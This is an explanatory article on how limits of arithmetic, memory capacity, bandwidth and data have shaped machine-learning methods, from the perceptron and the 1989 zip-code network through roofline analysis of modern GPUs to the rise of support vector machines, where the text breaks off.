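# Compute-limited and memory-limited eras in machine learning

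## What can limit a machine-learning system?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which computers derive the rules for a task from examples, instead of people writing the rules. The preferred methods have changed several times since the 1950s. Some researchers explain these changes by which resource was scarce at the time. They speak of compute-limited eras, when computers could do too little arithmetic, and memory-limited eras, when they had too little memory. The idea comes from engineers asking which resource a single program would work better with more of.

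An example is one piece of data the system learns from, such as an email labeled "spam" or "not spam", or a stretch of text paired with the word that comes next. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple spam filter might have one parameter for each word in the dictionary, add up the parameters of the words in a message, and flag the message if the total is high. The largest language models have trillions of parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the formula's answers fit the examples. Inference is using the trained model on new cases, such as tomorrow's email.

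Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a large table of parameters (a matrix). The result, after some light further processing, becomes the input of the next layer. So most of the computation in both training and inference is multiplication by large matrices.

### Arithmetic, memory and data

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Neural networks mostly run on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. The B200, a widely used data-centre GPU from the American company NVIDIA, peaks at 2,250 trillion FLOP/s (2,250 TFLOP/s) on the 16-bit numbers common in machine learning. NVIDIA lists 36,000 TFLOP/s for a board of eight, twice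 as much per GPU, because it assumes the chips skip multiplications by zero.

Memory has two measures that people often confuse. Memory capacity is how many bytes a machine can hold ready for its processor, and memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second move between the memory and the processor. NVIDIA's specifications for a system of eight B200 GPUs work out to 180 GB and 8 TB/s for each GPU. A server's ordinary main memory often holds more, hundreds of gigabytes, but delivers only about 0.5 TB/s to each processor, according to *Hardware*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The GPU's higher bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit millimetres from the processor in the same package and connect to it through thousands of short wires.

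Training a 20-billion-parameter model on one B200 is limited by memory capacity. Adam, a standard training method, needs 16 to 18 bytes per parameter, because the machine must keep the parameter, its latest correction and running averages of the earlier corrections. At 18 bytes, that comes to 360 GB, twice what the chip holds, so the program stops with an out-of-memory error however fast the chip is. The finished model would fit easily, since inference can use two bytes per parameter, or 40 GB in total. Lippe writes in *Training Larger Models on a Single GPU* that capacity is commonly the scarce resource for anyone training on a single device. One of the remedies he covers is activation checkpointing, in which the program discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed, which saves memory but requires more arithmetic.

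Horace He's *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles* (2022) describes a small experiment limited by memory bandwidth. An NVIDIA A100 GPU read a long list of numbers from memory, doubled each one and wrote the list back. He then had it double each number twice before writing back, then four times, and so on. The running time hardly changed until he reached 64 doublings, because moving the list took so long that the GPU could do the extra arithmetic in the meantime. For a single doubling, twice the bandwidth would have roughly halved the time, while twice the FLOP/s would have made no difference.

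The remaining resource that can limit a system is its training examples. A model that does far better on those examples than on new ones has overfitted, which means it has learned quirks specific to them. Horace He says that making such a model bigger wastes time. More or better examples would help.

A system is compute-limited if better results would need more arithmetic than its owners can afford, while memory and data suffice. It is memory-limited if the obstacle is memory capacity or bandwidth, and the term should specify which, because hardware that fixes one may not fix the other. It is data-limited if better results would need more or better training examples and extra hardware could not make up for them. A system whose GPU sits idle because a slow disk delivers examples late is not data-limited, since a faster disk would fix the problem.

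### The roofline

Capacity is mostly a matter of whether the work fits. The contest between arithmetic and bandwidth is subtler, and Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, gave programmers a formula for it:

attainable speed = min(P, I × β)

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, and β (beta) is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second. I is the arithmetic intensity of the work, the number of FLOPs it does for each byte it moves to or from memory. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the brackets.

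The formula comes from comparing two times. If a task needs F FLOPs and moves B bytes, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and moving the data takes at least B/β seconds. A chip can usually do both at once, so the longer time limits the speed. Dividing F by that time gives the limit, which is P if the arithmetic takes longer and (F/B) × β if moving the data does. F/B is the intensity, I.

On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula is a line that rises until it meets a flat ceiling, hence the name. The corner is at an intensity of P/β, called the ridge point. For a B200 this is 2,250 / 8, or about 281 FLOP per byte, which means the chip can do about 281 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Work of lower intensity is bandwidth-limited on that chip, and work of higher intensity is compute-limited.

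NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts 2 × M × N × K FLOPs for multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix, since each entry of the answer takes K multiplications and about as many additions. The bytes are those of the two inputs and the answer, at two bytes per number. Multiplying two 8,192-by-8,192 matrices therefore has an intensity of 2,730 FLOP per byte, almost ten times the ridge point. If a vector of 8,192 numbers replaces the second matrix, the intensity drops to just under 1, because the chip must still read the whole first matrix but uses each number in it only once.

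| Work on a B200 | Arithmetic | Bytes moved | Intensity (FLOP per byte) | Attainable speed | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table × table | 1.1 trillion FLOP | 403 MB | 2,730 | 2,250 TFLOP/s | compute |
| Table × 128 vectors | 17 billion FLOP | 138 MB | 124 | 993 TFLOP/s | bandwidth |
| Table × one vector | 134 million FLOP | 134 MB | 1 | 8 TFLOP/s | bandwidth |

When multiplying a matrix by a single vector, the B200 reaches 8 TFLOP/s, about a third of one per cent of its peak. The full matrix product requires 8,192 times as much arithmetic but takes only about 29 times as long, roughly half a millisecond compared with 17 microseconds.

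This is why people who train neural networks pass examples through each layer in batches. Every vector in a batch uses the same table of parameters, so the chip reads the table only once. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a 2025 guide by engineers at Google DeepMind, shows that the intensity roughly equals the number of vectors in the batch, as long as the batch is small compared with the table. With the 8,192-by-8,192 table, a B200 goes from bandwidth-limited to compute-limited at about 300 vectors.

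Whether a computation is compute-limited or bandwidth-limited depends on the chip as much as on the work. NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a consumer card, has a ridge point of 117, so the product with 128 vectors, at an intensity of 124, is compute-limited there but bandwidth-limited on the B200. The B200 still computes it more than four times as fast. Williams and colleagues gave a simpler example with two AMD processors of their day. The Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic rate of its predecessor, the X2, but the same peak memory bandwidth because it used the same socket. The ridge point moved from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, and programs with an intensity of 1 or less gained nothing from the new chip.

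Programmers can change the intensity too. Chips contain caches, small and very fast memories beside the arithmetic units, and a number still in the cache need not be fetched from main memory again. Kwack's *Roofline Performance Model*, from a 2026 course at Argonne National Laboratory, gives the example of a program that updates every point of a grid from its neighbours. For each point, it does 7 FLOPs and reads or writes eight numbers of eight bytes each, an intensity of 0.11. If the cache supplies all but one read and one write, the intensity rises to 0.44, and a bandwidth-limited program runs four times as fast with the same arithmetic. For this reason, Williams and colleagues counted only the bytes that travel between the caches and main memory, and preferred the name "operational intensity". Most engineers now say "arithmetic intensity" for the same count.

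The roofline is an upper bound, and real programs fall short of it. B200s usually reach 80 to 85 per cent of their peak, according to *How To Scale Your Model*. A task can also be too small to use the whole chip. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a single thread that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations on them. Its intensity of 1,000 operations per byte is far above the ridge point, but one thread cannot occupy thousands of arithmetic units, so nearly all of the GPU is idle.

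### One system, several limits

A real model mixes work of different intensities. In BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, matrix products account for 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic. The rest is low-intensity work, such as rescaling the numbers between layers. According to figures that Horace He quotes, the rescaling runs at about one 250th of the speed of the matrix products, largely because it is bandwidth-limited. At that speed, the remaining 0.2 per cent of the arithmetic takes about a third of the total running time, although a FLOP count alone would suggest that BERT is compute-limited.

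The limit can also change from one phase to the next. In the first phase, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a question to a language model in parallel, and the work is compute-limited if the question is long enough. In the second phase, called decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. For a single user, each token requires reading all the parameters again, at an intensity of about 1, so the same model on the same chip is now bandwidth-limited.

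The limits described so far are on speed, while compute-limited and data-limited, as defined above, concern the quality of the result. Speed affects quality when time or money is limited. For example, a team with one B200 and 100 billion tokens of text might want to train a model of one billion parameters in a day. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, a rule of thumb in Dive into Deep Learning, and the chip does 1,800 TFLOP/s at 80 per cent of its peak. The team can therefore process about 26 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of its text. It is compute-limited, and a second chip would help immediately.

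With the same chip and text but a month to work, the team can train a model of nearly 8 billion parameters, which just fits in memory. Three months allow enough arithmetic for 23 billion parameters, but at 18 bytes each these need about 420 GB, so memory capacity becomes the limit. Beyond some size, a larger model may stop doing better on text it has not seen, because it can learn no more from 100 billion tokens. The team is then data-limited, and more time or more chips will not improve the result much.

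Buying more chips has much the same effect as running one chip for longer. Thirty chips would do in a day what one does in a month if the work divided perfectly among them, but it doesn't quite, because the chips must exchange results over links that are slower than their own memory. On a B200, the links carry 0.9 TB/s in each direction, while the memory carries 8 TB/s. Spreading a model over several chips also combines their memory capacities, so a larger budget can lift the capacity limit as well as the compute limit. It helps with a shortage of text only if there is more text to buy.

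Chip makers, too, have to set a deadline before they can say how many chips a job needs. NVIDIA projects that training a model of 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month will take a quarter as many GPUs with its newer Rubin system as with the previous generation. If the training could take four months, a buyer would need no more of the older GPUs than of the Rubin ones, provided that the model and the text fit on the smaller installation.

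## What is the claim that eras alternate, and who made it?

The claim is that compute and memory have alternated as the scarcer resource over the decades, and that the methods that used the more plentiful one did best in each era. Alex Smola made this case most explicitly. He co-wrote a standard textbook on kernel methods before he became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and turned to neural networks.

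A kernel method labels a new handwritten digit, for example, by measuring how closely it resembles examples with known labels and giving the closest ones the most weight. Training requires a table of the similarities between every pair of training examples, called the kernel matrix, which grows with the square of the number of examples. A neural network stores only its parameters, and training goes through the examples repeatedly to adjust them. That takes much more arithmetic, but the examples can stay on disk until the program needs them. Smola's argument rests on this tradeoff between memory capacity and arithmetic.

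### From a lecture slide to a textbook

Smola stated the alternation most plainly on a 2015 lecture slide at Carnegie Mellon. He listed methods by decade, going from deep nets (neural networks with many layers) to kernel methods and back to deep nets.

In *What are the major factors that motivate us to use Neural networks*, a 2016 Quora answer, Smola explained the return to neural networks by changes in hardware. Processors, hard disks and network links all improve exponentially, he wrote, but disks improve fastest and networks slowest. People fill whatever disks they have, so data accumulates on many machines, and it is hard to move between them or to keep much of it in main memory. Meanwhile, GPUs provided 10 to 100 times the computing power of ordinary processors. Computers therefore had plenty of data, a fair amount of computing power and relatively little memory, and Smola thought deep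 learning ideal for such machines.

Smola wrote that kernel methods had suited the 1990s because datasets had thousands of examples and computers had at least 16 MB of memory. A kernel matrix takes 4 MB for 1,000 examples but 4 TB for a million. He acknowledged that clever mathematics could reduce the problem, and mentioned work by his student Zichao Yang and by Andrew Wilson. He recommended combining the strengths of both approaches, and did not predict that kernel methods would return to favor.

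In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), including Smola, start the story earlier. They write that research on neural networks languished from about 1995 to 2005 because training needed a great deal of arithmetic and datasets were small. At the end of the century, memory was plentiful but computing power was scarce, and MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, counted as huge. Kernel methods, decision trees and graphical models did better in many applications, did not need weeks of training, and came with theoretical guarantees.

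Then the web, cheap sensors and cheap storage supplied data, and GPUs supplied computing power. Memory grew more slowly than data. Models therefore had to use memory more efficiently, but they could use more computation to adjust their parameters, and the "sweet spot" moved to deep networks. In an earlier online edition of its *Introduction*, *Dive into Deep Learning* added that models usually become memory-efficient "by adding nonlinearities", simple functions between the layers without which a stack of layers could do no more than a single one.

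On this account, neural networks were both compute-limited and data-limited from 1995 to 2005. Plentiful memory only partly explains why other methods replaced them. A decision tree is a sequence of questions about an example, such as whether an email contains a certain word, and it needs no table of pairs. Its advantage over neural networks must have come from something else, such as needing little arithmetic or working well on small datasets.

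The textbook calls the shift in resources one of the reasons researchers rediscovered older designs, including convolutional networks, which suit images. It attributes recent progress not only to running old algorithms on faster machines but also to new ideas such as dropout, which adds noise during training to reduce overfitting.

### The textbook's figures

Zhang and colleagues support their argument with a table of typical datasets and computers. The first four columns below are theirs, and the other three are ratios of their figures.

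| Year | Dataset (examples) | Memory | Speed (machine) | FLOP/s per byte of memory | Bytes of memory per example | FLOP/s per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 100 (Iris flowers) | 1 KB | 100 thousand FLOP/s (Intel 8080) | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1980 | 1,000 (Boston house prices) | 100 KB | 1 million FLOP/s (Intel 80186) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1990 | 10,000 (character recognition) | 10 MB | 10 million FLOP/s (Intel 80486) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
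| 2000 | 10 million (web pages) | 100 MB | 1 billion FLOP/s (Intel Core) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 2010 | 10 billion (advertising) | 1 GB | 1 trillion FLOP/s (NVIDIA C2050) | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2020 | 1 trillion (social network) | 100 GB | 1,000 trillion FLOP/s (NVIDIA DGX-2) | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

FLOP/s per byte of memory compares arithmetic with memory capacity, whereas the ridge point compares it with bandwidth. The 1990 computer could do one operation per second for each byte of memory, and the 2020 machine could do 10,000. Arithmetic was scarcest relative to memory in 1990, shortly before kernel methods became dominant, which is the table's best support for Smola's claim.

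The ratio falls once and rises once, which is weak evidence for a repeating cycle. It also doesn't separate the eras cleanly, since it was 10 both in 1980, before kernel methods took over, and in 2000, when they were still ahead. Much of the later rise comes from GPUs. Smola wrote that a GPU has 10 to 100 times the power of an ordinary processor. If so, a 2010 computer without one would have had only 10 to 100 FLOP/s per byte, no more than the computers of 1970.

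On Smola's 2015 slide, the ratio instead stays at 10 for three decades and then rises to 1,000, with no dip in the 1990s. With those figures, the balance between arithmetic and memory could explain why neural networks came back, but not why they had lost ground to kernel methods.

Memory per example peaks in 1990, at 1,000 bytes. A 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image takes 784 bytes, so 10,000 of them would just fit in that year's 10 MB. Memory per example fell to 10 bytes by 2000, when the examples were web pages, and to a tenth of a byte by 2010. This ten-thousandfold fall would hurt any method that keeps its examples, or comparisons between them, in memory. Kernel methods were already short of memory in 1990, since the full kernel matrix for 10,000 examples would have taken 400 MB at Smola's four bytes per pair, forty times the memory available.

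The textbook also claims that computing power has outpaced the growth of datasets, but in the table this is true only after 2010. Between 1970 and 1990 both grew a hundredfold. Over the next twenty years, data grew a millionfold and computing power 100,000-fold. In the 2010s computing power grew by a factor of 1,000 and data by a factor of 100, which only brought FLOP/s per example back to its 1990 level. The return of neural networks therefore began when computers had fewer FLOP/s per example than in the 1980s.

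These ratios also give a rough idea of how large a network researchers could train. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each example. For 100 passes through the data in one week, the maximum number of parameters is the FLOP/s per example times 604,800 seconds, divided by 600. If the processor always ran at its peak, the maximum would be about a million parameters in 1990 and 100,000 in 2000.

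The 1990 network would have had 100 parameters for every training example and would have overfitted easily, so the small dataset would probably have limited researchers before the processor did. The 2000 network would have had one parameter for every hundred web pages and used less than half a per cent of the memory. More arithmetic would have helped a great deal, so training was compute-limited, as the textbook says.

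The same estimate for 2010 again gives 100,000 parameters. With ten billion examples, a single pass might be enough, which would raise the figure to 10 million, but at four bytes per parameter that network would still use only 4 per cent of the memory. Training it on all the data would have been compute-limited, even though Smola described the computers of the time as fairly rich in computation. His labels describe how a computer's resources compare with one another, not what stopped a particular model from improving.

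### How much depends on the choice of examples

The figures for 2000 depend heavily on the choice of dataset. The textbook describes MNIST as huge for around that time, yet its table uses 10 million web pages. Replacing the web pages with MNIST's 60,000 digits gives about 1,700 bytes and 17,000 FLOP/s per example. Memory per example would then still have been rising in 2000, and arithmetic per example would have been 17 times its 1990 level. Both datasets may be fair choices, since a search company had far more data than a university group testing a new algorithm, but one row of the table cannot describe both situations.

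The choice of machine matters too. The entries up to 2000 are single processors, but the DGX-2 is a server with sixteen GPUs. Dividing its speed by sixteen would leave about 60 FLOP/s per example in 2020, less than in 2010. In the table, computing power outpaced data in the 2010s partly because the 2020 machine has more chips. Organisations did buy more chips, so the comparison is reasonable, but it reflects spending as well as better hardware.

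Newer GPUs have roughly the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory capacity as the table's 2020 machine. Based on specifications in the revised online edition of Dive into Deep Learning, NVIDIA's H100 has about 12,400 FLOP/s per byte of memory, and its successor, the B200, has 12,500. The consumer RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 have 6,900 and 6,600. The ratio has therefore hardly changed between these generations, although the table shows it rising a thousandfold between 2000 and 2020.

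The hardware chapter of the revised edition states that the ridge point, the ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth, has risen over hardware generations. It has risen since the Opterons, but it fell between the latest generations, from 295 FLOP per byte on the H100 to 281 on the B200, and from 164 on the RTX 4090 to 117 on the RTX 5090.

### A history in which old methods do not return

In *Machine Learning Eras and their Bottlenecks*, AI researcher Tim Pearce divides recent history by a different kind of scarcity. In the 2000s, people wrote programs by hand to extract features from the data, such as descriptions of the corners and textures in an image, and a simple model learned from those features. The main limit on performance was the quality of the features. In the 2010s, neural networks learned the features themselves from labelled examples, and the limit became the number of labels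 people could collect.

In the 2020s, transformers learn from unlabelled data, for example by predicting the next piece of a text. This leaves a mismatch between what the model learned to do and what its users want. Developers reduce the mismatch with further training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of the model's answers.

Pearce describes the 2000s as limited by how people designed features, the 2010s by labeled data, and the 2020s by how people set the training task. None of these limits is a shortage of arithmetic or memory, though he does write that each era used more computing power than the one before because systems had to learn more by themselves. His account begins too late to include the earlier rise and decline of neural networks, so it could not show an alternation even if there was one.

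The two explanations are compatible, and Zhang and colleagues use both. In the same chapter as their table, they write that a key advantage of deep learning is that it replaces the labour of designing features by hand. A research group could have changed methods because a GPU made neural networks practical to train and because the networks then found better features than people did.

Pearce and Smola differ more on how one era gives way to the next. Pearce argues that a new era begins only when researchers find an approach that avoids the old bottleneck rather than widening it. In the 2000s, for instance, most people worked on better hand-made features, but progress came from doing without them. He guesses from this pattern that the next era will have no separate stage for fitting a trained model to its users' needs, though he warns that extrapolating from three cases is risky.

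Some of Smola's story fits Pearce's rule, since neural networks avoid the kernel matrix and so do not need the memory to hold it. The shortage of arithmetic is a counterexample. Researchers had published convolutional networks and other central designs by the late 1990s, but training them was slow. GPUs did the arithmetic 10 to 100 times faster rather than avoiding it, and methods that had been too slow became practical.

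## Why did early neural networks stall?

Researchers lost interest in neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and again in the mid-1990s. Slow computers played a part both times, but researchers also lacked a method for training more than one layer of the first networks, and the second decline came while computers were getting faster every year.

### The perceptron and the Mark I

Frank Rosenblatt of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo first simulated his perceptron on an IBM computer in 1957. Like the simple spam filter described earlier, a perceptron adds up the parameters, here called weights, of the inputs that are on, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. If it outputs "no" when the correct answer is "yes", the training rule raises the weights of the inputs that were on. In the opposite case the rule lowers them, and after a correct answer it changes nothing.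 If some setting of the weights gets every example right, the rule will find one after a finite number of mistakes.

In *The Perceptron* (1958), Rosenblatt adopted the view that a brain may not store images of what it has seen and may retain experience only as changed connections. A perceptron likewise stores weights rather than examples. Smola later cited this memory saving as an advantage of neural networks.

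Rosenblatt's team then built the Mark I, a machine for this one family of algorithms. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 light sensors where the film would be. Random wiring connected the sensors to 512 association units, each of which switched on when enough of its inputs were on. An active unit sent a voltage between −11 and +11 volts to a response unit, and the eight response units gave the machine's answer.

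Those voltages were the weights. A small electric motor set each one by turning a potentiometer, which works like a volume knob, and the positions of the 512 knobs were the machine's whole memory. Even at full power, a knob turned only a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To train the machine, an operator showed it a picture, pressed a button, read the eight lights and flipped a switch beside each wrong one. The motors of the active units then turned until the answer changed. Clearing the memory for a new experiment took about 20 minutes.

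The Mark I stored each weight in the part that used it, so it wasn't slowed by traffic between memory and processor. But it could hold only 512 weights, and a new kind of experiment could mean rewiring a plugboard. Rosenblatt's group spent 1961 to 1967 building Tobermory, a larger machine for speech with 12,000 weights stored in magnetic cores. By the time they finished it, ordinary digital computers could simulate perceptrons faster than purpose-built machines could run them.

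The perceptron also had a limit that faster hardware could not remove. Suppose a spam filter should flag messages that contain exactly one of two words. Each word alone must push the total over the threshold, so both together push it further over, and the filter wrongly flags messages that contain both. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They knew that networks with more layers could solve such problems, but researchers had no widely known way to train the lower layers. In the Mark I, the wiring between the sensors and the association units was fixed, and only the last layer learned.

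LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, dates the loss of interest to the publication of that book. Liu (2024), in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*, puts the start earlier, around 1965, when a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit rules) and Bernard Widrow's group turned to filters made of single neurons. Rosenblatt's group ran short of money, and he died in 1971.

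Minsky stopped working on neural networks well before he wrote the book. In 1951 he built one with 40 neurons from about 300 vacuum tubes. In an interview that Liu quotes, he recalled hoping that a large enough random network would learn to imagine things. He said he then decided that either the idea was bad or it would take thousands or millions of neurons, which he could not afford.

### What backpropagation added and what it costs

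Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, trains all the layers together. In the forward pass, the program computes the network's answer for one example and compares it with the correct answer. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first and calculates how much a small increase in each weight would change the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

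This calculation needs neurons whose output changes smoothly. The neurons of the 1950s to 1980s mostly output one of two values, so a small change in a weight usually left the output the same and didn't show which way to move the weight. LeCun attributes the choice of two-valued neurons largely to the need to save computation. With inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron only has to add up weights, while smooth neurons need a multiplication for each connection. He thinks backpropagation became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second.

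The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition for every connection between neurons. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations, because it uses each connection once to carry the error back and once to compute the correction to its weight. Training therefore takes about six FLOPs per connection per example, which explains the rule of thumb used earlier.

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained to read digits from American envelopes. Its first layer looked for 12 small patterns, each five pixels square, at 64 positions in a 16-by-16-pixel image. Each pattern used the same weights at every position, so the layer had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 parameters. The whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 parameters. Because parameters were reused within each image, the amount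 of computation depended on the number of connections.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per example | 64,660 connections × 6 | 388,000 FLOP |
| Examples processed | 7,291 digits × 23 passes | 167,693 |
| Total arithmetic | 388,000 × 167,693 | 65 billion FLOP |
| Average speed of the Sun-4/260 workstation | 65 billion ÷ 3 days | 250,000 FLOP/s |
| Time on a B200 at its peak | 65 billion ÷ 2,250 trillion | 29 microseconds |

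The B200 is about nine billion times as fast in theory, but it could not train this network in 29 microseconds. LeCun and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and corrected the weights after each digit. Each of the 167,693 corrections has to wait for the one before, and each takes only 388,000 FLOPs, far too few to keep a large GPU busy.

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in modern software. His laptop's processor trained it in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the Sun workstation. The same program ran more slowly on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, but he estimated that a GPU could gain another factor of 100 if the program processed all the digits in one large batch. He used shrunken MNIST digits because the original images appear to be lost. His network got 4.1 per cent of the test digits wrong, against 5.0 per cent in 1989.

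### What limited the 1989 network?

Memory capacity was not the limit. The network's parameters take 39 KB at four bytes each, and its training images take less than 2 MB at one byte per pixel. In a 1989 article quoted in Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Naomi Freundlich listed low-cost memory among the causes of the neural-network revival, along with faster computers and better learning rules.

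The error rates suggest a shortage of data. The network got 0.14 per cent of its training digits wrong but 5.0 per cent of new ones, so it had overfitted. More passes through the same digits would have helped little, and Karpathy found that extra passes alone did not substantially improve his version.

LeCun and colleagues had already used extra arithmetic to make up for a lack of data. They also tried an ordinary network with 10,690 connections and no shared weights, which got 8.1 per cent of the new digits wrong. The shared-weight design had slightly fewer parameters and did six times as much arithmetic per digit. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues took the idea further in a companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*. Their network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 parameters. Training again took three days, on a newer Sun workstation and with some printed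 digits added, and the network got about 4.6 per cent of the handwritten test digits wrong.

Karpathy then tried techniques from later decades on the same number of training digits. Shifting the images by a pixel to create new examples, dropout and a few other changes reduced the errors from 82 to 32 out of 2,007. They also made training take almost four times as long, so a run in 1989 would have taken nearly 12 days. Training on 50,000 digits for 100 passes, with no new techniques, reduced the errors to 54. That run processes 30 times as many images as the original run, which would have taken the Sun workstation about three months.

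The 1989 network was therefore data-limited, but a team with more data would soon have become compute-limited. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lull of 1995 to 2005 to scarce computing power and small datasets, but the two are hard to separate in this case.

### Neural hardware before GPUs

Other groups were already struggling with training times. Alex Waibel's speech-recognition network had about 18,000 connections, and LeCun and colleagues report that training it took 18 days on an Alliant mini-supercomputer. At about the same time, researchers training networks on spoken digits needed around 10,000 passes through their data, and a typical run took a week on a Convex C-1, another small supercomputer. They moved their program to IBM's GF11, a parallel machine designed for particle physics.

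The Connection Machine, which the company Thinking Machines sold from the mid-1980s, suited such work because it had up to 65,536 simple processors working at once. Researchers ran backpropagation on it, but it cost millions of dollars, few laboratories had one, and programmers had to write software specially for it. Thinking Machines went bankrupt in 1994.

Other engineers built the neurons directly into chips. Intel's ETANN, from 1989, had 64 neurons and stored about 10,000 weights as electric charge. Its analog circuits did the multiplications where the weights were stored. LeCun's department at Bell Laboratories spent about a decade on similar designs. An early one was a grid of resistors whose weights could not be changed after manufacture, so it was useless for most purposes. A later chip had 54 neurons but could not move data in and out fast enough to use them fully, whereas ordinary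 computers of the time were limited by the speed of their arithmetic.

The group's ANNA chip was built for convolutional networks, the shared-weight kind that read the postal codes. It kept recent inputs in small on-chip stores called shift registers, which raised its arithmetic intensity as a cache does. Its theoretical peak was 4 billion multiply-and-add steps per second. According to LeCun, it ran a network of 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, around 500 times faster than the best workstations. At that speed it did about 130 million steps per second, or 3 per cent of its peak.

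Machines for reading envelopes and checks at the Postal Service and banks nearly used these chips. The developers instead chose software running on digital signal processors, which were mass-produced chips for fast arithmetic on sound and images. The 1989 network already used one, on a board with 256 KB of memory, and classified more than 30 digits a second. Reading digits did not need a 500-fold speedup, especially because preparing each image took longer than recognising it. Two years after ANNA, reprogrammable chips called FPGAs could run convolutional networks just as fast.

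ANNA also did not speed up training, which was the slow part of the work. It ran networks that were already trained, and its 6-bit weights and 3-bit neuron outputs were too coarse for the tiny corrections that backpropagation makes. A researcher with a new idea still had to wait days or weeks for a workstation to finish training. LeCun attributes the failure of the early neural hardware partly to its inflexibility, and the later success of GPUs to their wide availability, general usefulness and good software.

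### Why interest faded in the 1990s

LeCun gives four causes for the second decline. Computers were slow, few tasks justified the cost of collecting large labelled datasets, neural-network software took great effort to write, and many institutions were reluctant to share their software. Typical workstations ran at about 10 million FLOP/s, and training even a simple convolutional network for handwriting could take weeks. LeCun and Léon Bottou had started writing their own simulator in 1987, but it became open source only in 2002, when few people still wanted it.

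Slow computers alone cannot explain when neural networks stalled. In Zhang and colleagues' table, computing power grew a hundredfold between 1990 and 2000. At that rate, the three-day postal-code run would have taken about 45 minutes by the end of the decade, yet interest collapsed during those years. Researchers would probably have wanted larger networks and datasets by then. They could still have tried many more ideas on small networks than LeCun's group could in 1989, but few chose to.

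One reason was that deeper networks were hard to train, however fast the computer. The sigmoid, a common type of smooth neuron, passes back at most a quarter of the error signal it receives, ignoring the effect of the weights. After ten layers, less than a millionth of the signal is left unless large weights make up for the loss, and the lower layers hardly learn. Most researchers therefore used a single layer between input and output, except in convolutional networks. LeCun does not list this problem among the causes of the decline, but he lists improved methods first among the reasons for the recovery around 2013.

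Better methods could require more computation, as Karpathy's 12-day estimate shows, and slow machines also made them harder to find. But better methods could also save arithmetic. By switching to SGD, Bottou trained a speech network like Waibel's on an ordinary workstation, while Waibel's group had needed a supercomputer.

Failures were also hard to interpret. In an interview quoted by Liu, Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, recalled that he and fellow graduate students at Berkeley built a network after hearing Hinton speak, in about 1981. It ran for two days on its first real problem without settling on an answer, and they went back to rule-based systems. Norvig blames the lack of computing power and thinks a modern machine would finish in about five seconds. But the students had written everything from scratch, about five years before backpropagation became popular, so a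 weak training method or a programming mistake could have caused the failure instead.

Neural networks still worked during the second decline. By the late 1990s, LeCun's team had a system that read between 10 and 20 per cent of all checks in the United States. Many researchers knew of such successes but were unimpressed. Norvig remembered people discussing what to change to fix one digit in the dataset, and he considered the approach over-engineered. His interviewer recalled hearing in about 2003 that neural networks were the best handwriting readers but too ad hoc to deserve much attention.

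Other methods also offered good accuracy with less trouble, and some came from LeCun's own laboratory. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared several classifiers on handwritten digits by accuracy, speed and memory use. Two of those colleagues, Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, developed the support vector machine.

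## Why did support vector machines win, and why did they stop scaling?

Vapnik had worked on the central idea since the 1960s. If each training example has two measurements, it can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a program can look for a straight line that separates the two classes. If one such line exists, infinitely many usually do. In 1963 Vapnik and Alexander Lerner proposed choosing the line with the widest margin, which is the distance from the line to the nearest example on either side. With a wide margin, a new example that differs slightly from the old ones still falls on the correct side. With more than two measurements, the line becomes a flat surface in a space of more dimensions, but the rule is the same.

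### How an SVM learns

Like a perceptron, an SVM multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The perceptron's training rule stops at the first separating line it finds, whereas SVM training finds the one with the widest margin. Real classes often overlap, so in 1995 Cortes and Vapnik let some training examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the line, with a penalty that the user sets through a number called C.

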